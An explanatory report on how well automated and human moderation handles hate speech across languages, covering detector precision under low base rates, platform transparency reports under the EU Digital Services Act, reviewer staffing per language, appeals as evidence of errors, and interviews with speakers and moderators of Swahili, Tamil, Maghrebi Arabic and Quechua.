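Suppose a detector catches 80% of hate speech and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. In 100,000 posts, 700 are hateful, and it flags 560 of them. It also flags 4,965 of the 99,300 harmless posts. Its precision is therefore about 10%, so nine flags in ten are mistakes. In general,

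precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of posts that are hateful, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. When p is this small, f matters far more than r. Catching all 700 hateful posts would raise precision only to 12%, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 53%.

This also affects comparisons between languages. In the 2026 audit, 0.60% of French tweets were hateful, compared with 0.11% of Portuguese ones. If a detector had 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate in both languages, about one flag in 11 would be correct in French and one in 58 in Portuguese. Harmless posts would be equally likely to be flagged in either language, but reviewers of Portuguese posts would spend almost all their time on false alarms.

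A detector can also be highly accurate and still miss most hate speech. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4o correctly classified 97.7% of 133 English posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Only three of the posts were hateful, and GPT-4o detected one of them.

### From test sentences to ordinary tweets

In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available detectors, including two general-purpose language models with 8 billion parameters. Average precision was 87.2% on functional tests such as HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on randomly sampled tweets.

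The detectors' performance falls less than the drop from 87.2% to 9.4% suggests. Guessing would score roughly 70% on the functional tests, where most sentences are hateful, and under 1% on the random tweets, so 87.2% is less impressive than it looks and 9.4% is much better than guessing. But hate speech is also rare in the posts a platform receives, and 9.4% is far too low for automatic deletion.

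Average precision was 23.1% in the European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. (These averages presumably cover only the best detector in each language, since they would otherwise be inconsistent with the overall figure of 9.4%.) Some of that gap may also come from differences in how common hate speech is. As a rough check using the 2026 audit, the last column of the table divides the best detector's average precision by the share of hateful tweets, which is the average precision expected from random guessing.

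| Sample | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Average precision | Multiple of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% | 51 |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% | 4 |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% | 87 |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% | 32 |
| German | 74 | 12% | 49 |
| English | 58 | 11% | 57 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% | 65 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% | 197 |
| India | 167 | 28% | 50 |
| Kenya | 59 | 10% | 51 |
| United States | 52 | 7% | 40 |
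| Nigeria | 51 | 5% | 29 |

The multiple is a crude measure, because even a perfect detector could not exceed 166 in French, where hate is more common. Still, it suggests that the division between European and other languages is too simple, since detectors do about as well in Indonesian as in English, and somewhat worse in Arabic.

The detectors failed most clearly in Turkish. Rarity can't explain this, because hate speech was more common in Turkish than in any other language except French. Ambiguity can't either, because annotators agreed with each other most in Turkish. Perspective was the best detector for Turkish, as it was in every sample except the American one. The researchers found only one popular open-source alternative for Turkish, compared with five for English.

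### Why India came out ahead of the United States

The country results in *HateDay* also don't match a ranking by amount of training text, which would put the United States first. Average precision was 42.9% in India, 30.9% in Nigeria, 12.3% in the United States and 9.1% in Kenya.

India leads partly because its sample contains more hateful tweets. Tonneau and colleagues found 430 in the Indian sample and 31 in the Kenyan one. The Indian result is about 20 times better than guessing and the Kenyan result nearly 60 times better, so Kenya ranks above India on this measure. But with only 31 hateful tweets, the Kenyan figure could easily have come out much higher or lower.

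Nigeria ranked second in *HateDay* but last in the 2026 audit, although both used tweets from the same day. Neither result is enough to conclude that detectors serve Nigerians better or worse than Americans.

### Local training on Nigerian tweets

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a separate Nigerian study, tested the value of adaptation on random posts. It collected 2.2 billion tweets from users in Nigeria, about 77% in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, with smaller shares in Hausa, Yoruba and a mixture of English and Pidgin. The four annotators were Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani, and three of them judged each labelled tweet. In a random sample of 30,000 tweets, 0.16% were hateful.

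| Detector | Average precision on random tweets |
|---|---|
| XLM-T (XLM-R with extra pretraining on tweets), fine-tuned on American posts | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 3.1% |
| Perspective | 4.3% |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets | 22.1% |
| DeBERTaV3, an English model, fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets | 29.7% |
| NaijaXLM-T, fine-tuned on Nigerian tweets | 34% |

NaijaXLM-T is XLM-R with continued pretraining on the 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets. The extra pretraining helped, but most of the gain over the ready-made systems came from about 4,000 local labels. This is better evidence for adaptation than AfriHate provides, because the test set was not gathered with the same keywords as the training data, which would have favored the fine-tuned models. On held-out tweets that did resemble the training data, the best models scored above 80%.

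How researchers collect training tweets seems to matter a lot. The team first searched for 89 words associated with hate and 45 names of commonly targeted groups. Nearly all the hateful tweets in that collection contained one of these words, but about 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none. Training a detector only on the first collection would leave out most of the kinds of hateful tweets that Nigerians post.

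To find more varied examples, the researchers trained a model on the keyword tweets and used it to score 100 million others. They labelled 100 tweets from the top-scoring 10%, retrained the model and repeated this 25 times. In the resulting collection, 72.5% of hateful tweets contained none of the original keywords. Adding these tweets significantly improved detection on the random sample.

The 2026 audit casts some doubt on how well the gain lasts. It included the World Bank's public Nigerian detector, from the *NaijaHate* project, but Perspective ranked the Nigerian tweets better, even though its average precision was only 5%. Each of the two random samples contained only about 50 hateful tweets, so chance may account for part of the difference. Different labelling rules may also be a reason, because *NaijaHate* counts attacks on people from the north, south or east of Nigeria as hate speech,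 whereas the audit's list of protected groups doesn't mention region. If so, a platform that downloads a locally trained model may still have to pay for labels that follow its own policy.

### What detectors confuse with hate

Most of the highest-scoring tweets in the 2026 audit were not hate speech. On average, 38% of the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful, such as an insult to one person that had nothing to do with a protected group. These tweets often outnumbered the hateful ones at the top of the ranking. The detectors also misjudged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, like the condemnations in HateCheck, and tweets whose meaning depended on context or a small change in spelling.

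*HateDay* identifies another cause. The target groups that academic datasets concentrate on are often not the ones people attack most in ordinary tweets. A detector can learn to recognise abuse of immigrants very well but have little training on the religious or ethnic insults common in a particular country.

GPT-5.1, a stronger language model, did not solve the problem. It caught most hate but also wrongly flagged many harmless tweets, even though its prompt included explicit instructions to treat merely offensive posts as harmless. Some of these wrong flags may reflect a difference in rules, because the prompt also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, which the annotators' definition did not mention. The model gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers couldn't reduce the wrong flags by raising its threshold.

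The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but no results on random samples seem to be available for them. Accurate flagging is hard when hateful posts are so rare. If 0.29% of posts are hateful and a model catches 80% of them, at least half its flags will be correct only if it wrongly flags no more than about one in 430 harmless posts.

### How much people would have to read

Detectors are much better at ranking posts than at making final decisions. In the 2026 audit, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so human reviewers could start there. The rest are harder to find. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10% of each day's tweets. For Nigeria, *NaijaHate* estimated that reviewers could find up to 60% of them by reading the top-scoring 1%, or about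 10,000 tweets a day, of which roughly one in ten would be hateful.

In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues estimated the staff and money this workload would require, assuming that moderators read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three moderators judge each tweet. Finding 80% of hateful tweets in the eight languages would take about 26,700 moderators and cost 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one moderator per tweet, both figures would fall by two thirds, but ambiguous posts would not get a second opinion.

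A platform can spend less by concentrating on posts that people see. About two thirds of the hateful tweets received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while 11% of them received 80% of the engagement. The researchers therefore ranked tweets by

score = h × log(1 + e)

where h is the detector's hate score and e is the number of early interactions. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate this way would cost 7.9% of revenue, including 1.3% for English and 0.8% for French and German together. The other five languages account for nearly three quarters of the total, although the assumed wages are much lower in most of them ($4.53 an hour for Arabic, $20 for English). Arabic and Turkish add the most, because detectors rank tweets so badly in those languages that people have to read far more of them.

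So a platform that spent the same amount per tweet in every language would protect Turkish speakers much less than French speakers. The exact cost estimates are unreliable, since an earlier version of the audit put the total at 2.9% instead of 7.9%. The simulation also assumes that moderators act quickly and never make mistakes, and it leaves out the costs of management and training.

### What Twitter removed

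Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets again five months later. About 20% of the hateful ones were gone, ranging from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English. Users had probably deleted some of them, and account suspensions explained only 8.6 percentage points. After allowing for differences between accounts, the researchers found that hateful tweets were not significantly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, but scams and adult content were.

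The relation between hate and removal didn't differ significantly between languages, but the sample had only 32 hateful Portuguese tweets, so it could have missed a large difference. Removal rates also didn't clearly follow the quality of detection. In Turkish, which had the worst detector, 23% of hateful tweets were removed, compared with 20% in French.

Suspensions varied more. Twitter had suspended 27% of the Arabic accounts whose sampled tweets weren't hateful, and 11% of the English ones. The audit didn't determine how many suspensions were mistakes, and many of the accounts may have been sending spam or adult content, so the higher Arabic rate isn't necessarily a sign of severe over-moderation.

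These results all come from one day on one platform, shortly before Elon Musk bought it. The 2026 audit included only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset, so Tamil and Swahili are missing. Extending the method to them would take a lot of labeling, since finding the 32 hateful tweets in Portuguese took 90,000 individual labels, nearly 3,000 for each one. For a smaller language, the sampling method that Wei and colleagues proposed would be more practical.

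## Platform records: language coverage, reported accuracy and staffing

Outside researchers can sample public posts, but only a platform has complete records of its moderation decisions, appeals and reviewers. Platforms publish some of these records, mostly because European law requires it. The published records cover far more posts than any academic test, but each platform calculates its own error rates, and figures for the worst-served languages are usually missing.

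### Meta's claim to cover 98% of people online

Meta (2026) announced in March that its new AI systems for enforcing its rules work in "languages spoken by 98% of people online", compared with about 80 languages before, and can adapt to regional slang, code words and the changing meanings of emoji. Meta plans to introduce them over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

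The announcement doesn't list the languages or say how many there are. Since the percentage counts people, the languages with the most speakers affect it most. If about six billion people are online, the other 2% are 120 million people, who could speak most of the world's 7,000 languages. It's also unclear how the percentage counts bilingual people. A Breton speaker who also speaks French may count as covered even if the systems can't process Breton.

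Coverage also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a system covers a language if it returns decisions on posts in that language, even bad ones. Qwen3Guard is meant to cover 119 languages, but its larger version missed 77% of the implicit hate in romanised Hindi.

In Meta's early tests, the new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of these results is broken down by language, and none concerns hate speech.

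Before deploying a model, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and waits until the model consistently beats the company's current methods. This is a sensible test in Spanish, where Meta has thousands of reviewers. In a language Meta has only just begun to cover, there may be no experienced reviewers to compare the model with and almost no existing moderation, so a poor model could improve on current methods and pass the test.

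By June 2026, Meta had replaced about half of its human moderation on Facebook and Instagram with AI and aimed to replace more than 90% by the end of the year, according to the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026). The page is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. The percentages are only a rough guide, because it is unclear from the page whether they refer to decisions, working hours or staff. A cut of that size would matter particularly for small languages, because Meta's models learn from reviewers' decisions.

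### Error rates outside the European Union

Meta publishes a single worldwide measure of wrongful enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

A global average can hide very poor results in a small language. Suppose 1% of Facebook's removals are in one language, and only 40% of those are correct. If 91% of removals in all other languages are correct, the global figure is still 90.5%.

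Meta also estimates how common various kinds of harmful content remain. Its estimate for adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, a drop Meta attributes to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. This estimate is also worldwide, and images of nudity depend little on language, so it provides little evidence of how well moderation works in different languages.

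Neither the March announcement nor the global report gives error rates by language outside the EU. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists separate reports for India, Brazil, Türkiye, South Korea and other places, but most of their descriptions concern particular legal duties, such as handling removal requests or following election rules, and none mentions error rates by language. One of these reports may contain some, but a Tamil speaker in Chennai would have trouble finding out how often Meta wrongly deletes Tamil comments.

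The EU reports may reduce the pressure for worldwide disclosure. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions, made a recommendation on transparency. Meta pointed to the detail in its regulatory reports and declared the recommendation complete. Those reports include account restrictions across EU member states, from which people in Kenya or Sri Lanka can learn very little.

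### The European duty to report by language

The Digital Services Act sets a general duty to report accuracy. Article 42(2)(c) also requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to report the accuracy indicators separately for each of the member states' 24 official languages.

Until 2025, platforms chose their own report formats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a machine-readable template, which very large platforms first had to use for reports covering July to December 2025. They must publish reports every six months, within two months of the end of each period, and keep them online for five years.

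The template asks for three indicators, accuracy, precision and recall, and an explanation of how the platform calculated them. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the law does not define what "accuracy" must be computed from. A platform could have experts check a random sample of decisions, or it could count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct, which costs almost no money.

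The reporting duty leaves out many people who need it. Platforms don't have to report on Turkish and Arabic, which have millions of speakers in the EU but are not official EU languages. In the 2026 Twitter audit, public detectors were worse at ranking hateful tweets in Turkish than in any other language. The duty does cover Irish, which Joshi and colleagues placed in the same class as Zulu and Swahili.

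### What eight platforms reported

The first reports under the new template came out in February 2026. The European Commission praised them in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) for making it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. But Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) audited the reports of eight large social platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and found compliance problems at all eight.

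| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages (see below) |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | By country |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | By country |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | By country |
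| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | None |

The audit is inconsistent about LinkedIn. Trujillo and colleagues credit it in one passage with reporting on 22 languages, but later criticise it for reporting by country. The first account is probably right, because elsewhere they count only three platforms that reported by country: Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content, and used countries as a substitute. This works tolerably well for Hungary but badly for Belgium, which has three official languages. It also hides linguistic minorities in every country. For example, errors that affect Turkish speakers in Germany can't be identified from a figure based mostly on German-language posts.

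### Why Facebook can be 100% accurate and miss half

Facebook can have an accuracy of 1.00 with a recall of 0.52 because so few posts break the rules. If 500 of 100,000 posts did, Facebook would miss 240 of them and wrongly remove about 11 harmless ones, giving an accuracy of 99.7%, which rounds to 1.00. Accuracy would be close to 1.00 in all 24 languages even if recall were very low in some of them.

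The three indicators also make it possible to work out what share of the evaluated items broke the rules. If that share is p, counting missed and wrongly flagged items as in Chouldechova's equation gives

1 − accuracy = p × [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

Solving for p gives under 1% for Facebook, about 1% for YouTube's user content, roughly 7% for LinkedIn, about 75% for Pinterest and X, and 96% for TikTok.

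If each platform calculated its three indicators from a single set of items, almost everything in TikTok's set broke the rules, so it probably wasn't a sample of ordinary videos. On the same assumption, TikTok's systems wrongly flagged more than half of the few harmless items in the set. Their high precision therefore shows little about how the systems treat ordinary posts.

Snapchat's figures of 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy can't all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, errors could make up at most about 11% of items, but 84% accuracy means errors on 16%. Snapchat may have averaged each indicator separately over several types of content.

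YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements but only 0.15% for user content. Read literally, the second figure means that its automated systems miss 99.85% of the user content that breaks the rules, which is so high that recall must be defined in an unusual way here. Platforms may count missed items differently. Searching large random samples of the posts left up is expensive. Counting only the violations that somebody eventually found would be cheaper, but it would make recall look higher.

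These differences make a ranking of platforms meaningless. Comparing languages within one platform is more reasonable if the platform used the same method and a large enough sample for each language.

### Two sets of records that disagree

Platforms also send their statements of reasons to the DSA Transparency Database, where the counts should match those in the half-yearly reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules. Facebook's counts were close, with 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. LinkedIn's were 0.15 million and 4 million, and YouTube's counts for user content were 0.17 million and 30 million.

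Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no statements as fully automated. Researchers who rely on the database would therefore underestimate how much of Meta's moderation runs without people. X labelled nearly all its statements as involving no automation, although it had supposedly dealt with nearly every item on the day it was posted.

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of records at some companies. They recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. This would catch missing languages and wrong codes, but not a misleading definition of recall.

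Some of these faults may already be gone. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* links to a second round of reports from August 2026, which the audit doesn't cover.

### Facebook's figures for 24 languages

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, just before the new template took effect. For each official language, it gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions on content that Meta later reversed. Meta calls this an approximate indicator of accuracy, and warns that some reversals don't correct an error and some errors are never reversed.

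The table shows these rates and the number of reviewers for each language. The last column is the number of reviewers divided by the number of Facebook users in the countries where most speakers live, for languages where this can be reasonably estimated from the report.

| Language | Automated actions reversed | Reviewers | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 | – |
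| Italian | 23.1% | 343 | 9 |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 3,045 | – |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 111 | – |
| German | 18.5% | 635 | 17 |
| Czech | 16.6% | 87 | 13 |
| Portuguese | 16.5% | 2,154 | – |
| Danish | 16.2% | 23 | 5 |
| French | 15.7% | 606 | – |
| Hungarian | 14.3% | 56 | 8 |
| Finnish | 13.3% | 22 | 7 |
| English | 10.7% | 310 | – |
| Latvian | 10.2% | 3 | 3 |
| Slovak | 9.8% | 69 | 21 |
| Polish | 9.7% | 135 | 6 |
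| Swedish | 9.7% | 63 | 9 |
| Greek | 9.1% | 42 | 6 |
| Lithuanian | 8.0% | 11 | 5 |
| Bulgarian | 6.9% | 60 | 13 |
| Croatian | 6.8% | 56 | 24 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 | – |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 | – |
| Romanian | 6.0% | 84 | 7 |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 13 | 11 |

If these rates measured errors, Facebook's automated moderation would be wrong about three and a half times as often in Spanish as in Slovenian. The theory predicts the opposite, since Spanish has far more training text. Apart from Maltese, languages with more reviewers tend to have higher reversal rates. The rank correlation is 0.48 including Maltese and 0.66 excluding it.

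One explanation is that reversals depend on somebody noticing a mistake. Suppose 10% of removals in one language are wrong, and half of the affected users appeal and win. The reversal rate is 5%. In another language, 20% of removals are wrong, but only one in ten affected users appeals and wins, so the rate is 2%. The second language looks better even though its removals are wrong twice as often.

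The mix of content probably matters too. Over the same six months, the number of posts Facebook restored after complaints was 1% of the number it removed for spam, 2.5% for hateful conduct, 8% for nudity and 13% for fraud. These counts include removals by people. A language with a lot of fraud and little spam would therefore have a high reversal rate even if Facebook's systems worked as well in that language as in any other.

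Spam made up 56% of Facebook's automated removals in the EU, and hateful conduct only about 2%. Automation accounted for 99% of spam removals, but 49% of hateful conduct removals and 15% of bullying removals. An overall accuracy figure for Polish or Danish therefore mostly reflects performance on content like spam, which takes little understanding of the language to detect. The figures would be far more useful if Meta reported accuracy on hateful conduct separately for each language.

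Meta reports an overall reversal rate of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together, which is lower than the Facebook rate in any of the 24 languages. The overall figure presumably includes many items with no identified language, such as accounts or pictures. Meta doesn't report the number of automated actions in each language, so the very high rate for Maltese could be based on thousands of posts or a few dozen.

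### Who reviews Maltese

Meta's table of reviewers covers Facebook and Instagram together. Spanish and Portuguese account for about two thirds of its 7,932 places, because those teams also cover countries outside Europe. The table lists one reviewer for Maltese and none for Irish.

Meta has three reviewers each for Estonian and Latvian, too few to review posts in either language around the clock. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes at least four people working ordinary hours. Meta says its global review team works 24 hours a day, but that can't be true of these two languages. If someone posts a threat in Latvian at night, either software decides what to do with it or it waits until morning.

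The number of reviewers per user also varies widely, with Croatian having about nine times as many per Facebook user as Latvian. This comparison is rough, partly because the reviewers also handle Instagram and many people in Latvia post in Russian. Smaller languages don't always have fewer reviewers per user, since Slovak has nearly four times as many as Polish.

Meta has around 4,600 reviewers for content that can be judged without knowing the language, such as nudity. They can't review content that depends on the language, such as an insult in Maltese. Meta also has reviewers for languages outside the EU's 24 official languages, but the report doesn't give their numbers, including those for Turkish and Arabic.

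The harmonised staffing figures are not much clearer. Trujillo and colleagues note that X reported slightly more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Meta counted all its moderators as proficient in English, with 4% working only in English. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who work without regard to language but didn't explain what they do. One person can also count towards several languages, so adding up the figures for each language would overstate the workforce.

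The number of reviewers shows whether anyone is available to read a language, but not how many posts each person has to judge or how well they judge them. Dividing reviewers by the number of posts in each language would measure effort better, but Meta's report doesn't give those post counts. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't necessarily improve moderation of a dialect if they misread it, as annotators misread African American English.

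### What appeals can prove

Although many people never appeal, Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue in their theoretical paper that the records can still prove that a platform made at least a certain number of mistakes. If R is the number of removals reversed on appeal and ε the share of those reversals that did not really correct a mistake, the number of wrongful removals F satisfies

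F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

The bound doesn't depend on why people appealed. If few people appeal, R is smaller and the bound is weaker but still valid. The bound requires that the reversals come from the removals under study and that the second reviewer applied the same rules to the same evidence.

In one example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its one million removals, or 30,000, will be wrong, and then reverses 47,000 on appeal. It has broken the promise unless more than 36% of the reversed removals were correct.

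The same reasoning gives some idea of how serious Facebook's 20.6% reversal rate for automated actions in Spanish might be. Suppose Meta had promised 96% precision in Spanish, the figure Facebook reported for all languages in the following half-year. It would have broken that promise unless over four fifths of the reversals were something other than corrections. That is possible, since Meta's rate counts all reversals, and a company may restore thousands of posts at once after withdrawing a faulty rule. The rate would still be worth investigating.

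Platforms have not promised any level of accuracy in advance. The EU requires them to disclose their accuracy afterwards but not to set a target, so no result can count as a failure. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for each type of content and each language, along with the number of decisions and reversals.

A related problem arises if a platform calculates its precision from appeals. The appeals record then can't be used to check the published figure, and the platform can raise that figure by rejecting more appeals. Facebook's reported precision of 0.96 is almost exactly one minus the overall reversal rate of 4.1% from the previous six months. This may well be a coincidence, but how the precision is calculated matters more than its value.

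Reports from users can reveal missed content in a similar way. A platform admits a miss when it leaves a reported post up, then removes it after a second review. With T correct removals and C admitted misses, recall can be at most T/(T + C), or slightly more if some of the later removals were not real misses. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed about 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, and 190,000 after complaints from people who had reported them. Even if all the removals were correct, recall could be at most about 99%. That limit is too high to be useful, given that Facebook reported a recall of 52% for its automated systems in the next six months.

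We also learn nothing from an appeal if the second reviewer misreads the post in the same way as the software, a danger Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge. They warn that their method can't establish fairness, and that it gives less protection to groups who appeal less.

People in the EU use their right to appeal. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues cite a total of about 165 million contested decisions, of which platforms reversed roughly 30%. Independent bodies that settle disputes outside court disagreed with platforms in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but there were only about 1,800 cases, brought by unusually persistent people. Meta reports that these bodies reversed 295 of 491 decisions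 about Facebook and that it implemented the bodies' decisions in 32% of disputes.

A platform that published targets for each language could set them so low that it never missed them, and small languages would often have too few decisions for a reliable test. But the companies already have most of the necessary counts. For Maltese, even the raw numbers of removals, appeals and reversals would be much better than a single percentage.

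## Interviews and surveys: how speakers, moderators and developers describe the failures

Platforms publish little about how accurately they moderate Tamil or Swahili, so researchers have asked people who post in these languages, moderate the posts or build software for the languages. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights nonprofit, ran a large project of this kind in 2024 and 2025. It covered Swahili, Tamil, the Arabic dialects of the Maghreb (Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia) and Quechua, a group of Indigenous Andean languages with around 10 million speakers. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) brings the four studies together.

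| Language | Interviews | Survey respondents | Had content removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | 14 | 111 | 41% |
| Swahili | 23 | 143 | 22% |
| Tamil | 17 | 147 | 58% |
| Quechua | 15 | 161 | 42% |

(The Quechua counts are what remains after subtracting the other three studies from the project's totals of 69 interviews and 562 respondents.)

### Why the percentages are not error rates

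The survey asked whether respondents had ever had a post removed, and nobody checked whether the posts broke the rules, so the last column is not a reliable ranking of how badly platforms treat each language. Suppose a platform wrongly removes one harmless post in 10,000. Someone who posts five times a day for three years has a 42% chance of losing at least one post this way, and the chance rises to 67% at ten posts a day. Tamil respondents may post more than Swahili respondents, or about riskier subjects.

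The respondents weren't a random sample either. Local partner organisations distributed the survey, and people who had already clashed with a platform were probably more likely to answer. The Maghrebi survey took place during the war in Gaza, which participants blamed for the heaviest censorship they had seen. Some of the Quechua respondents post only in Spanish, so the removal of their posts isn't evidence of how platforms treat Quechua.

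Users' explanations are a poor guide to why their content was removed. Bhatia and Elswah asked 83 Tamil respondents why they thought a platform had removed or restricted their content. Fifty-five said it wanted to silence their opinion, and only one said it didn't understand their language. In interviews, many Tamil speakers did blame a bias towards English, but a former moderator said that posts criticising the government disappear in both Tamil and English. Some apparent unequal treatment of languages may therefore be political, and users have no way to tell which.

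The interviews are better evidence of how companies organise moderation than of how often moderators make mistakes. If a Kenyan moderator says her job included judging Tanzanian posts, at least one company probably assigned work this way, but her account doesn't show how often she was wrong.

### Who reviews the posts

Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, interviewed six moderators, six current or former platform employees and two digital rights advocates, and held focus groups with about 25 internet users and content creators. The moderators received posts from any Arab country, regardless of their own dialect. Words can differ in meaning even within the Maghreb, where *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia.

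Many creators said that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people use in prayer and to express joy. A researcher at a social media company suggested that this happens when nobody on the team knows enough to catch such mistakes during training. This is a plausible guess. Posting the same comments with and without the phrase would be an easy way to check the creators' claim.

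Elswah's Swahili study has the best evidence on working practices, because 14 of its 23 interviewees were current or former moderators. Contractors in Nairobi hired almost exclusively Kenyans to judge posts from across East Africa. One former moderator described asking a quality analyst, who was also Kenyan, about puzzling Tanzanian posts. The analyst said to make a decision and discuss it later in training, and the moderator lost marks if the decision proved wrong. When neither the moderator nor the analyst understands Tanzanian posts well, a company's internal accuracy scores can look fine even while harmless posts by Tanzanians are removed.

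Time pressure makes this worse. One moderator had a target of 1,000 items a day, or about 25 seconds each in an eight-hour shift with an hour's break. Moderators working on Meta's content also had to review English posts from countries such as Norway and the United States, so the number of Swahili-speaking reviewers overstates how much time they spend on Swahili.

In the Tamil study, a policy lead at an unnamed American company said that Tamil posts may reach reviewers as machine translations into English. Interviewees spoke most forcefully about failures involving caste. A Tamil journalist said that platforms never remove *para*, a Tamil slur against women of a particular caste, when people report it, though they do remove a comparable Hindi slur. When the journalist posted a screenshot of abuse, the platform removed the screenshot and left the original up. In HateCheck, detectors similarly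 flagged sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it.

Quechua moderators had to apply rules that a company had translated from English into Spanish. Elswah and colleagues report that some harmful Quechua terms stayed up because they had no Spanish equivalent and so matched no rule. One company also machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Many developers were surprised that companies relied on such tools for Quechua, because they thought the technology wasn't ready. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media* notes that there is little research on how well language models analyse posts in particular low-resource languages.

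### Global rules and local rules

The project found three arrangements, which differ both in the rules and in who applies them.

| Arrangement | Rules | Typical reviewers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Mostly the same everywhere | Often from another country, or reading a translation | Meta, X, YouTube |
| Local | Some vary by region or country | Often from another country | TikTok |
| Multi-country | Vary by country | From the country in question | JamiiForums |

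Company representatives defended global rules as workable at scale and harder for governments to influence. Moderators also found them easier to learn. But many of these rules come from American laws and norms and suit some places poorly.

TikTok adjusts some of its rules by country or region. Moderators had to remove Tanzanian videos of khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, but could leave up Kenyan ones, because khat is a cash crop in Kenya. A video of a woman in short sleeves was acceptable from Tunisia but not from the Gulf. Moderators of Arabic content found the distinctions confusing, and experienced ones wrote their own guides for new colleagues.

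Adapting a platform's rules to national norms can also protect local prejudice, because people who want to challenge those norms, such as gay people or critics of the government, may lose their posts. One Indian company banned criticism of Periyar, a campaigner against caste, in Tamil but allowed it in other Indian languages.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site with about three million users, assigns moderators to posts from their own country, so Rwandans, for example, review Rwandan posts. Digital rights activists praised the results, but the studies don't compare the site's error rate with TikTok's or Meta's. JamiiForums also relies more heavily on human reviewers than those companies do.

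A platform can choose its rules and its reviewers separately. TikTok localised its rules but gained little local knowledge, because its contractor still hired mostly Kenyans. Using local reviewers with common rules seems more promising.

### How users get round moderation

People who distrust moderation change how they write, using tricks that can serve both journalists and harassers. Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots, so some users leave the dots out and stretch the words, which other people can still read. Others replace the word "Palestine" with a watermelon emoji. Tamil speakers insert asterisks, reorder the letters of a colloquial insult or replace it with its classical equivalent.

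Some Quechua speakers write a post in Quechua when they expect a platform to remove the Spanish version. This is decent evidence that they have seen Quechua posts escape moderation, but it doesn't show what share of harmful Quechua posts escapes.

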